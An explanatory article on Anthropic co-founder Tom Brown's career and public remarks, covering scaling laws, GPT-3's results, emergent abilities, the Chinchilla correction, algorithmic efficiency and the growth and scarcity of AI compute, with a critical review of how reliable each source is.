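# Tom Brown on scaling, compute and why a safety lab builds frontier models

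## Who Tom Brown is and where his views are recorded

Tom Brown is an engineer and AI researcher, and one of the seven founders of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. As its chief compute officer, he is responsible for the hardware on which the company trains and runs them. Earlier, at OpenAI, he was first author of the 2020 paper on GPT-3, which led much of the field to believe that making such models bigger makes them better. Anthropic describes itself as a company devoted to AI safety, and it also competes to build the most capable AI. Brown has talked in public about why scale works and why people who worry about AI might want to build it themselves. He has not written an essay or a book on either subject, so his views are recorded only in a handful of talks and interviews of uneven quality.

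### Some basic terms

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage of text. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the passage and predicting again. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and its size is the number of parameters. Training sets the parameters by having the model predict a very large amount of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

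Loss measures how badly the model predicts, and the model is trained to lower it. For a single token, loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, about 2.3 if it was one tenth, and zero if it was one. Researchers report the average loss over a large amount of text.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model and, by extension, the chips, data centres and electricity that supply it. The quantities grow so fast that people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. According to The Batch's *GPT-3 Gone Wild, Covid Tech Roundup, AI for Sushi*, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, has 175 billion, an increase of a little over two orders of magnitude. The largest comparable models from Google and Microsoft at the time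 had 11 billion and 17 billion.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. GPT-3 was one in 2020 but is now long out of date. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend and value. Training a model only to predict text does not produce alignment, because the model will continue a false statement as fluently as a true one.

### From startups to Anthropic

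Brown has a master's in engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that covered computer science and brain and cognitive sciences, according to The Org's *Tom Brown*. Most of the detail about the following years comes from his August 2025 interview with the Lightcone, a podcast of the startup investor Y Combinator, which is transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*. In the summer of 2009, aged 21, he became the first employee of a company that two friends had started. He said that at school he had done the tasks people gave him, like a dog waiting for someone to fill its bowl. Working in a startup, which dies by default, felt more like being a wolf. He calls that change of attitude the most valuable one he has made.

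He was then the first engineer at a mobile advertising company, where by his own account he struggled badly with programming. In 2012 he and a friend started a company to simplify the running of servers, but he left because he couldn't see a mission in it that he would want to work on for life. He next worked at Grouper, which arranged drinks between two groups of three friends. The Org lists him as Grouper's co-founder and chief technology officer, but Brown says he joined a company founded by Michael Waxman. Grouper mattered to his later career mainly because Greg Brockman, then at the payments company Stripe and later a co-founder of OpenAI, was a keen customer.

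Around the time Brown left Grouper in June 2014, some friends told him that AI might reach human level within their lifetimes. He recalled, in a public conversation reported by the Indian news agency IANS (2026), that he thought this far-fetched but also thought it would matter more than anything else in human history if it happened. Other friends found his plan to work on AI strange, compared worrying about AI safety to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and doubted he would be any good at the work. He had a poor grade in linear algebra and some success with startups, and he spent about six months going back and forth between working on AI and founding another company.

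In a conversation that Anthropic filmed among its founders, one speaker, almost certainly Brown, remembers asking his advisers in 2016 how someone with startup experience and no great gift for mathematics could contribute to AI safety. According to Heuristica's transcript, *Building Anthropic*, some told him he would have to be "super good at decision theory", the formal study of rational choice. Others thought dramatically powerful AI was unrealistic, so there was no problem to work on. Only a few people encouraged him. The advice about decision theory made more sense then than it does now, because much of the early work on AI safety was mathematical theory about idealised agents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which specialised in that work, was one of only three places where Brown thought he might apply, along with the AI laboratories DeepMind and Google Brain.

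Brown decided that he needed six months of study before applying anywhere, and he took a three-month contract with the streaming company Twitch to pay for it. He told the Lightcone that his curriculum was an online course in machine learning, practice problems from the competition site Kaggle, and textbooks on linear algebra and statistics. He did the exercises on a graphics processor that he paid for with Y Combinator credits. Most of the material was about classifying images, because that was what the courses taught in 2015. He does not recommend the same plan to people starting now.

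When OpenAI announced itself, Brown wrote to Brockman at once and offered to help, even by mopping the floors. Brockman answered that few people understood both machine learning and distributed systems, in which many computers work on one job. A few months later OpenAI needed someone to build a StarCraft environment, software that lets an AI system play the video game and learn from it, and gave Brown the job. He did no machine learning there for his first nine months. But OpenAI had told him, as his advisers had not, that ordinary engineering was a way to help with AI safety. His career since then has rested on that premise, which is open to dispute because the same engineering also makes AI more powerful.

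Brown co-wrote an early piece of alignment research, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind. The reading list for 80,000 Hours' *#23* (2018), a podcast interview with Jan Leike, credits the paper to Paul Christiano, Leike, Brown, Miljan Martic, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, who is now Anthropic's chief executive. Its method means designers don't have to write down exactly what they want. A person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward on which the first system trains. Researchers later used the technique, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models from text predictors into assistants.

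After about a year Brown left for Google Brain. The Org reports that he worked there in Ian Goodfellow's group on attacks that fool machine-learning systems and on defences against them. He returned to OpenAI a year later. He spent 2018 and 2019 on the engineering that led up to GPT-3, including the move from Google's specialised chips, which GPT-2 had run on, to graphics processors. In a press statement about the paper, OpenAI described him as a researcher working on the "efficient scaling of neural networks". In *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, Brown (2020) called himself one of many authors on a project that had taken up nearly all of OpenAI.

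All seven of Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020, as Palazzolo of *The Information* notes, and they started the company in 2021. About 25 people from OpenAI had joined within a few months, by Brown's count. His two main jobs in the first year were to build the training software and to get enough compute to train a model. By December 2024 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, was describing him as co-founder and chief compute officer.

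In 2026 he also took on a political role. The Trump administration and Anthropic had fallen out so badly that the government put export controls on the company's most advanced models. According to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), Brown played a key part in repairing the relationship by talking repeatedly with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

### The public record

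Brown's known appearances, in order of date, are these:

- August 2020. A twenty-minute remote talk to fellow language researchers about GPT-3, covering what led up to it, what it was bad at and what might come next.
- December 2023. A fireside chat at a dinner for company executives, which the host published in extracts as Salesforce Ventures' *In Conversation With Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown* (2023). Brown explained how Anthropic trains its models and said that "weak AGI" already existed, AGI being artificial general intelligence.
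- December 2024. A guest slot in a keynote at Amazon's re:Invent conference, transcribed by Chiang, in *Think in Context*. Brown talked about programming Amazon's Trainium chips and announced that the next generation of Claude would train on a very large cluster of them.
- December 2024 or January 2025. The founders' filmed conversation, in which all seven discuss how they came to AI and how Anthropic's safety policy works. CEOInterviews' *Tom Brown*, a profile on a site that collects executives' statements, dates it to January.
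- August 2025. The Lightcone interview, about 35 minutes long, which is the fullest account of his career and of his work on compute.
- 2 September 2026. A fireside chat with Lutnick in front of ministers at a G20 meeting on innovation in Chapel Hill, North Carolina.
- 29 September 2026. A 26-minute panel at the White House with Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, for the launch of the website America.gov. Energy took up much of it, and the panel also discussed AI safety and a new industry declaration on responsible development.

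### How far to trust it

Software produced the transcripts, and most of its mistakes are harmless. In the Lightcone interview, AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, appears as "Alex Neck". The 2020 talk opens with the title of the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, with "few" transcribed as "two". A reader who knows the subject can correct these, but a misheard number would be harder to spot because it would look as plausible as the right one.

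Remarks in the founders' conversation are harder to attribute, because seven people talk across one another and Heuristica's transcript does not identify the speakers. The story about the advisers is probably Brown's. Its speaker has a startup background, hesitates for six months and then gets into OpenAI by offering to do engineering, which matches the Lightcone interview and does not fit any of the other founders. One-line interjections don't contain enough detail to identify the speaker in this way.

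CEOInterviews's profile of Brown contains errors, although the site says it uses both AI and human reviewers to confirm who is speaking. The profile credits Brown with the remark that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties more capable models to stronger safety and security measures, "creates healthy incentives". A transcript with speaker labels attributes the remark to Chris Olah, another founder. According to the profile, Brown also said in the 2020 talk that he was pursuing certain research goals at Anthropic, which did not yet exist. That error probably came from the video's description, which was written years later.

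CEOInterviews' *Tom Brown on public policy* also leaves out Brown's hedges. It presents as a direct quotation his forecast that AI was likely to enter every part of life within five to ten years. In the site's own full transcript, he introduced the forecast with "it seems like" and closed it with "unless something greatly updates what I think". The website HyperAI's written version of the Lightcone interview paraphrases him loosely throughout, so it is not evidence of his wording.

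Brown's hosts and audiences may also have influenced what he said and how it was recorded. Salesforce Ventures, which edited his answers for clarity and length, is an investor in Anthropic. Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute, and Brown told its audience that Claude had written about half of his speech, though he may have been joking. At the G20 he praised a post by President Trump in favour of data centres, weeks into a reconciliation that Brown had helped to arrange. The praise was partly diplomatic, but he may well have meant it, since he had called for more American data centres on the Lightcone a year earlier. The Lightcone interviewers ask friendly questions and don't press him on the objections to what Anthropic does.

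The papers Brown co-authored are not a reliable record of his own views, because an author list shows little about how much of the reasoning was his. He is a co-author of the scaling laws paper, the 2020 study of how loss falls as models grow, and Amazon's host introduced him as one. But Brown told his audience that year that he had been "only kind of tangentially related" to the work and had mostly used its results.

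Brown's recollections can be wrong, as anyone's can. He told the Lightcone that he joined OpenAI about a year after June 2014, which is before OpenAI existed; in the founders' conversation the date is 2016. That slip matters less than the fact that he said almost everything on record about the years before Anthropic after the bet on scale had succeeded. The exception is his August 2020 talk, which he gave within months of the GPT-3 paper, when he had no company of his own to promote. He told his listeners then how unsure he had been that the experiment would work.

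## Scaling laws and what surprised Brown about GPT-3

In 2019 a group led by physicists at OpenAI measured how a language model's loss depends on the resources used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) covers models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text. Loss fell smoothly and predictably as the group added parameters, data or compute. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws.

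The scaling hypothesis is the broader claim that making models and their training larger will keep producing more general ability. The laws could hold even if the hypothesis failed, because loss only measures how well a model predicts text. A model might predict text a little better with each increase in size and still never learn to follow an argument.

In his August 2020 talk, Brown described scaling laws as relating a model's inputs to "a certain loss". By September 2026, according to IANS, he was calling them a recipe for which combinations of compute, data and model size "resulted in a given level of intelligence". Kaplan and colleagues did not measure intelligence, so the later wording assumes the scaling hypothesis, which holds that models become more intelligent as they are scaled up.

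### How the power law works

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, fitted this curve to their models:

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

L is the loss and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A formula like this, which raises a quantity to a fixed power, is called a power law. Multiplying the compute by 1,000 multiplies the loss by 1,000 to the power −0.048, or about 0.72, which is a fall of about 28%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3%. Halving the loss takes nearly two million times as much compute.

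Loss is a logarithm, so small changes in it matter. At one petaflop/s-day, the formula gives a loss of 2.57, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% on the correct next token. At 1,000 petaflop/s-days, the loss falls 28% to 1.84, and the probability doubles to about 16%.

A power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes. The line can't go on forever, because nobody could predict human writing perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor to the formula, below which loss cannot fall. It also treats the law as "a local empirical model" and not a universal theorem, since the slope differs between experimental settings.

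Kaplan and colleagues estimated that their equations would start to contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, the first big test of the law, was already close to that region. It had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which at roughly six operations per parameter per token comes to about 3,600 petaflop/s-days.

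### A "production function"

Brown told his 2020 audience that he liked to read the scaling-laws paper as an economist would. In economics a production function gives the output a firm can get from each combination of inputs, such as labour and machinery. Here the inputs are parameters, data and compute, and the output is a lower loss. (Strictly, the function is for a Transformer, the neural-network design that the GPT models use.)

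The comparison fits well because a larger model needs more text to learn from, much as a factory with more machines needs more workers. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty. They also found that the details of the design hardly mattered within wide limits. For example, varying the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on loss. A laboratory could therefore use cheap experiments on small models to decide how to spend a large budget.

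Brown helped write the optimised software for the models, which fits his modest description of his role. The research questions came from others. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic with Brown, recalled that people in the 2010s kept saying big data was important. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, he said he had asked "the dumbest possible question", which was how big the data should be and how much it helped (Kaplan, 2025).

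Nobody involved had a good theory of why the lines were straight. Brown described the physicists as working between the mathematicians, who prove things, and the engineers, who try things to see what works. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained small Transformers on random walks through a random network, data with no power laws in it, and the loss still followed a power law. This counts against the natural guess, as a general explanation, that the power laws come from language, which is full of them. For instance, a few words account for most of what people write.

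### The three predictions behind GPT-3

Brown began his talk with GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers had tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained for, such as translation and summarisation, and Brown said it was terrible at them. One summarisation baseline picked three sentences at random from the article. Alec Radford, who was writing the paper, found it hard to publish such poor results. But the scores rose with model size, and the paper hinted, on little evidence, that still larger models would do better.

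The scaling laws quantified the hint. They also showed, though this got less attention, that models predicted later tokens in a passage better than earlier ones because they had more context, and that larger models gained more from that context. Brown said this basically became in-context learning in GPT-3, where the model picks up a task from instructions or examples in the prompt without further training.

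OpenAI then had three predictions to test: loss would keep falling along the line as models grew, in-context learning would get stronger, and lower loss would bring better results on actual tasks. The scaling-laws paper had not examined the link between loss and tasks, so the last prediction was based on GPT-2. Brown guessed there was "maybe a 60% chance" that the curve would hold, and he said the physicists were more optimistic. He thought the bet was worth making at those odds.

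To test the predictions, Brown and colleagues trained eight models ranging from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2 had. They kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged and trained every model on 300 billion tokens. Then, without changing the models' parameters, they ran dozens of tests in which the prompt contained an instruction alone, one worked example, or as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100.

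The loss stayed on the line, with at most a slight departure, for another two orders of magnitude of compute. (Brown said three in the talk.) In-context learning also grew with size. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, adding examples to the prompt cost the smallest model almost 20 points of accuracy and gained GPT-3 about 10. These are some of GPT-3's scores from Brown and colleagues, in per cent correct:

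| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Analogies from a US college entrance exam | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |

The stray-symbols task is the best evidence of learning from the prompt, because it is artificial and unlikely to appear in ordinary text. The Winograd scores show no such learning. Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns new tasks from its examples or mostly recognises tasks from its training, and they thought the answer probably varied by task.

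The best-known chart in the paper shows accuracy averaged over 42 benchmarks, with the gap between prompts with and without examples widening as models grow. Brown called it a weird way to present the results and said an earlier draft had even included translation scores in the average, though they use a different scale. He put more weight on the long appendix of separate charts, where lower loss went with better performance on most but not all tasks.

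The clearest failure was natural language inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another. Brown showed a chart and described the result as "just flat, random guessing", adding that he didn't know why. His description is accurate for the smaller models. It also fits GPT-3's score on a related test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, which was 49.4% when guessing would give 50%. But it is too harsh on GPT-3's inference results. On the hardest round of the ANLI test, GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best system of the time.

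A bug also left some test questions in the training data, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues compared scores with and without the suspect questions and found little difference on most tests. They marked the doubtful results and withheld the worst affected ones.

### Was GPT-3 a surprise?

Accounts of GPT-3 usually describe its abilities as a surprise to everyone. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called its performance with few or no examples "surprising behavior". *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a workshop on the model whose participants found it remarkable that scale alone had produced such abilities. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Bowman wrote that GPT-3's ability to learn practical tasks from a few examples "appears to have been discovered only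 after it was trained".

Brown told it differently in 2020. He presented in-context learning as one of the predictions the project set out to test, and said the early signs of it had not really surprised people. He said this after the results were in, when it is easy to remember having expected them. But "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", published four months before the GPT-3 paper, had already reported that larger models made better use of context. So the general trend was a real prediction, but nobody had forecast how well GPT-3 would do at any particular task, and to that extent Bowman is right.

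Brown was astonished by how far the straight line in the scaling laws extended. In 2020 he said the laws fitted the loss over seven orders of magnitude, which he called "a crazy large amount". In the 2025 Lightcone interview he put the figure at twelve, according to InfoCaptor's transcript. He said he had never seen anything hold over such a range, and that it convinced him to move all his work into scaling.

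His earlier figure is the better one. Kaplan and colleagues reported trends over eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters and a little over two in data. They wrote "more than seven" in the abstract and never mentioned twelve. Bowman later reproduced an OpenAI chart that shows a single trend across ten orders of magnitude, from a small prototype to GPT-4. Brown may have been thinking of this longer range, or the transcript may be wrong. Even eight orders of magnitude is a very unusual range.

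He has also said that the scaling laws changed his expectations about timing. At the G20 in 2026, he recalled that the researchers had concluded the breakthrough might come in under 10 years instead of 50. He was less definite in a 2020 talk, where his short answer about the next five to ten years was "I don't know".

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Two years later, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, including Brown, argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers can predict a larger model's loss but not which specific abilities it will have. They compared this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than any single day.

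Their main example was GPT-3's arithmetic. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the full model got 80%. Memorization doesn't explain the result, because Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, also looked like calculation errors.

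Researchers call a skill emergent if it is absent or negligible in smaller models and appears in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these sudden jumps in ability come from how researchers score the tests. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to single-digit accuracy of about 22%, 43% and 93%, a much steadier climb. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct sums, the sudden jump largely disappeared.

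This is a good argument against the idea that something abrupt happens inside a model at a certain size. It is a weaker argument against the practical point Ganguli and colleagues were making. Someone who needs a sum done needs every digit to be right, and a smooth curve on some other measure helps developers only if they knew beforehand to watch it. Scoring also can't explain every result. Bowman, citing results on 202 tasks, noted that performance on some of them stays level, gets worse or fluctuates as models grow.

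Brown has been fairly consistent in trusting the scaling curve to predict a model's loss, but finding out what the model can do by using it. In 2025 he said on the Lightcone podcast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success at coding had surprised Anthropic, as had how much its successor could do when working on its own. A friend of his had a program without its source code, and Claude reconstructed a readable version in ten minutes; she estimated the job would have taken her three days. Brown expected such surprises to continue.

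### The correction on model size and data

Kaplan and colleagues made an important mistake in the scaling-laws paper when they advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, they would make the model about five times larger and use only twice the data. "Big models may be more important than big data", they wrote, and OpenAI followed that advice when it built GPT-3.

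Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They modelled loss as a sum of three parts:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains E as the loss an ideal model would still have because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on only D tokens. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly three times as much of each. They blamed much of the disagreement on a training setting that had made extra data look less useful than it was.

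DeepMind demonstrated the point with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It beat Gopher, another DeepMind model that was four times larger and had used about the same compute. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio, the compute used for GPT-3 could have trained a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

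This changes the best mix of inputs in Brown's production function, but not the function itself. It also means that GPT-3, though successful, could have performed better with the same compute, and that the hundredfold increase in parameters was partly a mistake.

### "Do the stupid thing that works"

Brown recalled that many researchers also disliked scaling because they thought it was inelegant and wasteful, just throwing money at chips. He said they mocked it with a meme of a jester whose only idea is to "stack more layers". His answer was "do the stupid thing that works", which he called Anthropic's slogan, or something like it.

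The record favours Brown on whether scaling works. Shortly before GPT-3, critics pointed out that doubling a model's size had improved the best LAMBADA score by only 1.5 points, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised that score by 18 points. Bowman notes that the original GPT could not generally write coherent text, while GPT-3 was useful for a wide range of language tasks, even though their designs hardly differ. GPT-3 was trained with about 20,000 times as much compute.

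The slogan is a weaker answer to the charge of waste. On the GPT-3 curve, each 28% cut in loss requires another thousandfold increase in compute, so a better method could be very valuable. The Chinchilla correction was one such method, and Brown told his 2020 audience that GPT-3's architecture was "totally outdated" and that a better one would have improved the model. The people who scaled models up also kept looking for ways to do it with less compute.

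In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues also expected that scaling up next-token prediction would hit limits and would probably need to be combined with other approaches. They suggested learning goals from people, adding images, and reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

### Scaling since 2025

Scaling now applies to reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. In his June 2025 talk, Kaplan said that modern models are trained in two phases. They first learn to predict text in pre-training, then learn to do useful tasks through reinforcement learning. He said that both phases have scaling laws and that more compute in either improves performance.

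Kaplan's evidence for scaling in reinforcement learning was an experiment from about 2021. Andy Jones, a researcher working alone with perhaps a single graphics processor, wanted to study the scaling of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, but that was too expensive, so he used Hex, a simpler board game. He trained players with different amounts of compute and rated them, as in chess, by how often they beat one another. The ratings rose in straight lines as compute increased. Kaplan thought the field had been too slow to notice this.

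Hex is a board game, and the result does not establish a law for language models. Kaplan also cited evidence closer to practice from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR had found that the length of the tasks models could complete, measured by how long they would take a person, was doubling about every seven months. That trend supports the scaling hypothesis more directly than any loss curve does, because it measures useful work. But it can't show how much of the gain came from compute and how much from [better algorithms](#), data or training methods, since all of them were improving together.

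Reinforcement learning also depends on being able to tell success from failure. Kaplan said it was easy to apply to code that must pass tests and to mathematics with a known answer, and that progress in both areas had been explosive. He said Anthropic was still developing models that could supply a more nuanced reward for other skills, such as telling good jokes, writing good poems and having good taste in research.

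## Compute as the source of progress and as its bottleneck

Brown makes two claims about compute. In August 2025 he told the Lightcone podcast, according to InfoCaptor's transcript, that "you get more intelligence if you spend more compute with the right recipe". A year later he told G20 ministers that the supply of compute now limits progress. The first claim could be true without the second. If chips were plentiful and good ideas scarce, more compute would still help, but the shortage of ideas would be the main limit on progress.

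The recipe matters because a better one gets more out of the same chips. Brown had helped to measure how much more.

### How efficiency multiplies compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much better methods had reduced the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. The target was the score of their own copy of AlexNet, which had the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the ImageNet test images. They trained later designs from scratch, mostly with public code and little tuning, and recorded when each one reached that score. They calculated the compute by multiplying the operations per image by the number of images in one pass through the data and by the number of passes.

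GoogLeNet, a 2014 design, needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet for the same task. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times less, because it took 22 times fewer passes and half the calculation per pass. The compute required therefore halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law at its original rate, a doubling every two years, would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11.

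The figure of 44 depends on details of how the models were trained. AlexNet was already almost as accurate after 62 of its 90 training passes, and Hernandez and Brown calculated that the saving would have been 30-fold if its training had stopped there. This would lengthen the halving time by less than two months. A small change to the training schedule also often raised the measured savings two- to fourfold.

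A bigger doubt is whether image recognition is typical of AI. For machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in the compute needed in only three years. They thought their method understated progress, since it can't count advances that make something possible for the first time. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) later put the doubling time for efficiency at about nine months, but with a 95% range from under four months to over two years.

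Hernandez led the research, and Brown helped with the first experiments, the scoping and the debugging. On the Lightcone, Brown credited the paper to Hernandez alone. He was struck that growth in compute and growth in efficiency "stack together".

They stack by multiplication. Efficiency that doubles every 16 months grows about 1.7 times a year. If compute grows threefold a year, which is roughly the rate Brown gives for spending, then:

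$$3 \times 2^{12/16} \approx 3 \times 1.7 \approx 5$$

The result is growth in effective compute, the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to reach the same performance. At fivefold a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in a little over four years, while compute alone would take more than six. Hernandez and Brown made a similar calculation for 2012 to 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold and efficiency 25-fold, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold, though they called this estimate more speculative than the rest of the paper.

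The fivefold figure is also rough. The 1.7 comes from image recognition in the 2010s, and the 3 is for spending, which grows at a different rate from compute because a dollar usually buys more compute each year, though a shortage can raise prices.

### Is spending growing threefold a year?

Brown said on the Lightcone that spending on "AGI compute" was growing roughly 3x a year, which he called "just bonkers". He thought the growth was locked in for 2026 and slightly less certain for 2027. He said that if the trend continued, the build-out would be bigger than both the Apollo and Manhattan projects in 2026.

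Nobody publishes accounts for "AGI compute", so any estimate depends on what one counts. The research group Epoch AI has the best public estimates. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) compares Anthropic with OpenAI. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) covers the total chip capacity available, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) covers the chips sold each quarter.

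| What is growing | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's spending on compute | about 4x |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | about 3x |
| Total computing power of AI chips, since 2022 | about 3.3x |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | about 2.5x |

Brown's figure is about right for the leading labs but low for his own company, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly. The labs can outpace the industry for now because, as Epoch AI estimates, most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so they can take a larger share. Eventually their growth has to fall to the rate at which the world adds chips, which has already dropped from roughly sixfold a year in 2023.

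The comparison with Apollo has the same problem. Apollo cost about $26 billion (roughly $300 billion in today's money), and the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion (somewhat over $30 billion today). Capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, so by that measure the build-out has easily passed both projects, as Brown forecast. Anthropic's spending, now close to $40 billion a year, has passed the total for the Manhattan Project but is far below Apollo's.

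Such comparisons are common in the industry. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said the build-out makes Apollo look "almost small". At the G20, Brown called the build-out bigger than the railroads of the 1800s. That may be true in dollars, but according to the company blog Lightsource, railroads still hold the record as a share of the economy.

### Three families of chip

Anthropic uses GPUs, the graphics processors that most of the industry relies on, along with Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Brown said the company uses all three because it can get more chips that way than from any one family, and because some chips are better for training and others for inference (running a finished model).

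The first reason has become stronger since he gave it. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips. A lab whose software ran only on Nvidia's hardware couldn't have used those TPUs.

Using three chip platforms takes extra engineering time. Performance engineers write low-level code that keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, and code tuned for one platform doesn't carry over well to another. Brown said Anthropic has to split these engineers across all three, "which is a ton of extra work". Researchers can also lose time, because they experiment fastest on reliable software. He recalled that OpenAI moved from TPUs to GPUs partly because PyTorch, the software for programming the GPUs, was better than TensorFlow, its equivalent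 for the TPUs.

At Anthropic, Brown has accepted more difficult software work in exchange for more chips. This is decent evidence that he believes what he says about compute being scarce, since a company that could buy all the compute it wanted from one supplier would have little reason to make that trade.

### What is in short supply

In 2025 Brown expected power to be the biggest constraint on the build-out, especially in the United States. He said making it easier to permit and build American data centres was one of Anthropic's main policy goals. By September 2026 he was telling ministers that compute is "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress", according to IANS's *Build data centres to win AI race* (2026). He said there was a huge shortage of power and labour, and asked them for permits to build on land and enough construction workers.

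There is good evidence that compute is short. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying Anthropic customers running into usage limits and outages in April. Both sources cover serving customers, but Brown was talking about "all of our progress". Research competes for the same chips, so a shortage in one probably hurts the other, but outsiders can't easily see by how much.

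Money seems to be less of a problem, at least for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the $50 billion build-out that the company announced in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Lenders have since committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems (a gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor) and about $15.2 billion for data centres at five sites. The lenders wanted protection, so Broadcom and Google agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stop. Lenders without Broadcom's guarantee, who are also repaid last, charged 8.5% interest, while most of the others charged 5.75%. Sites that already had a large power connection, permits and a construction pipeline were hard to find, and Anthropic used several developers at once to get enough of them.

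The Information argues the opposite, that capital is the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. This may be truer of companies without the backing of a company like Google or Broadcom. But Michael Intrator, whose company CoreWeave borrows heavily to rent out AI chips, agrees with Brown about money. He told Fortune (2025) that the constraint is physical and has little to do with funding or policy. Brown would presumably disagree about policy, since permits were the first thing he asked the ministers for.

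Other speakers at the G20 meeting agreed with him about power and labour. Dong Jing (2026), writing for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reported Elon Musk's warning that AI chips would be at least 15 gigawatts short of power in 2027. Musk said chip output was growing 40 to 50% a year, while available power outside China was growing only 10 to 20%. He was probably measuring output by the number of chips or the power they draw, because their total computing power grows much faster. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta already couldn't find enough skilled workers to build its data centres.

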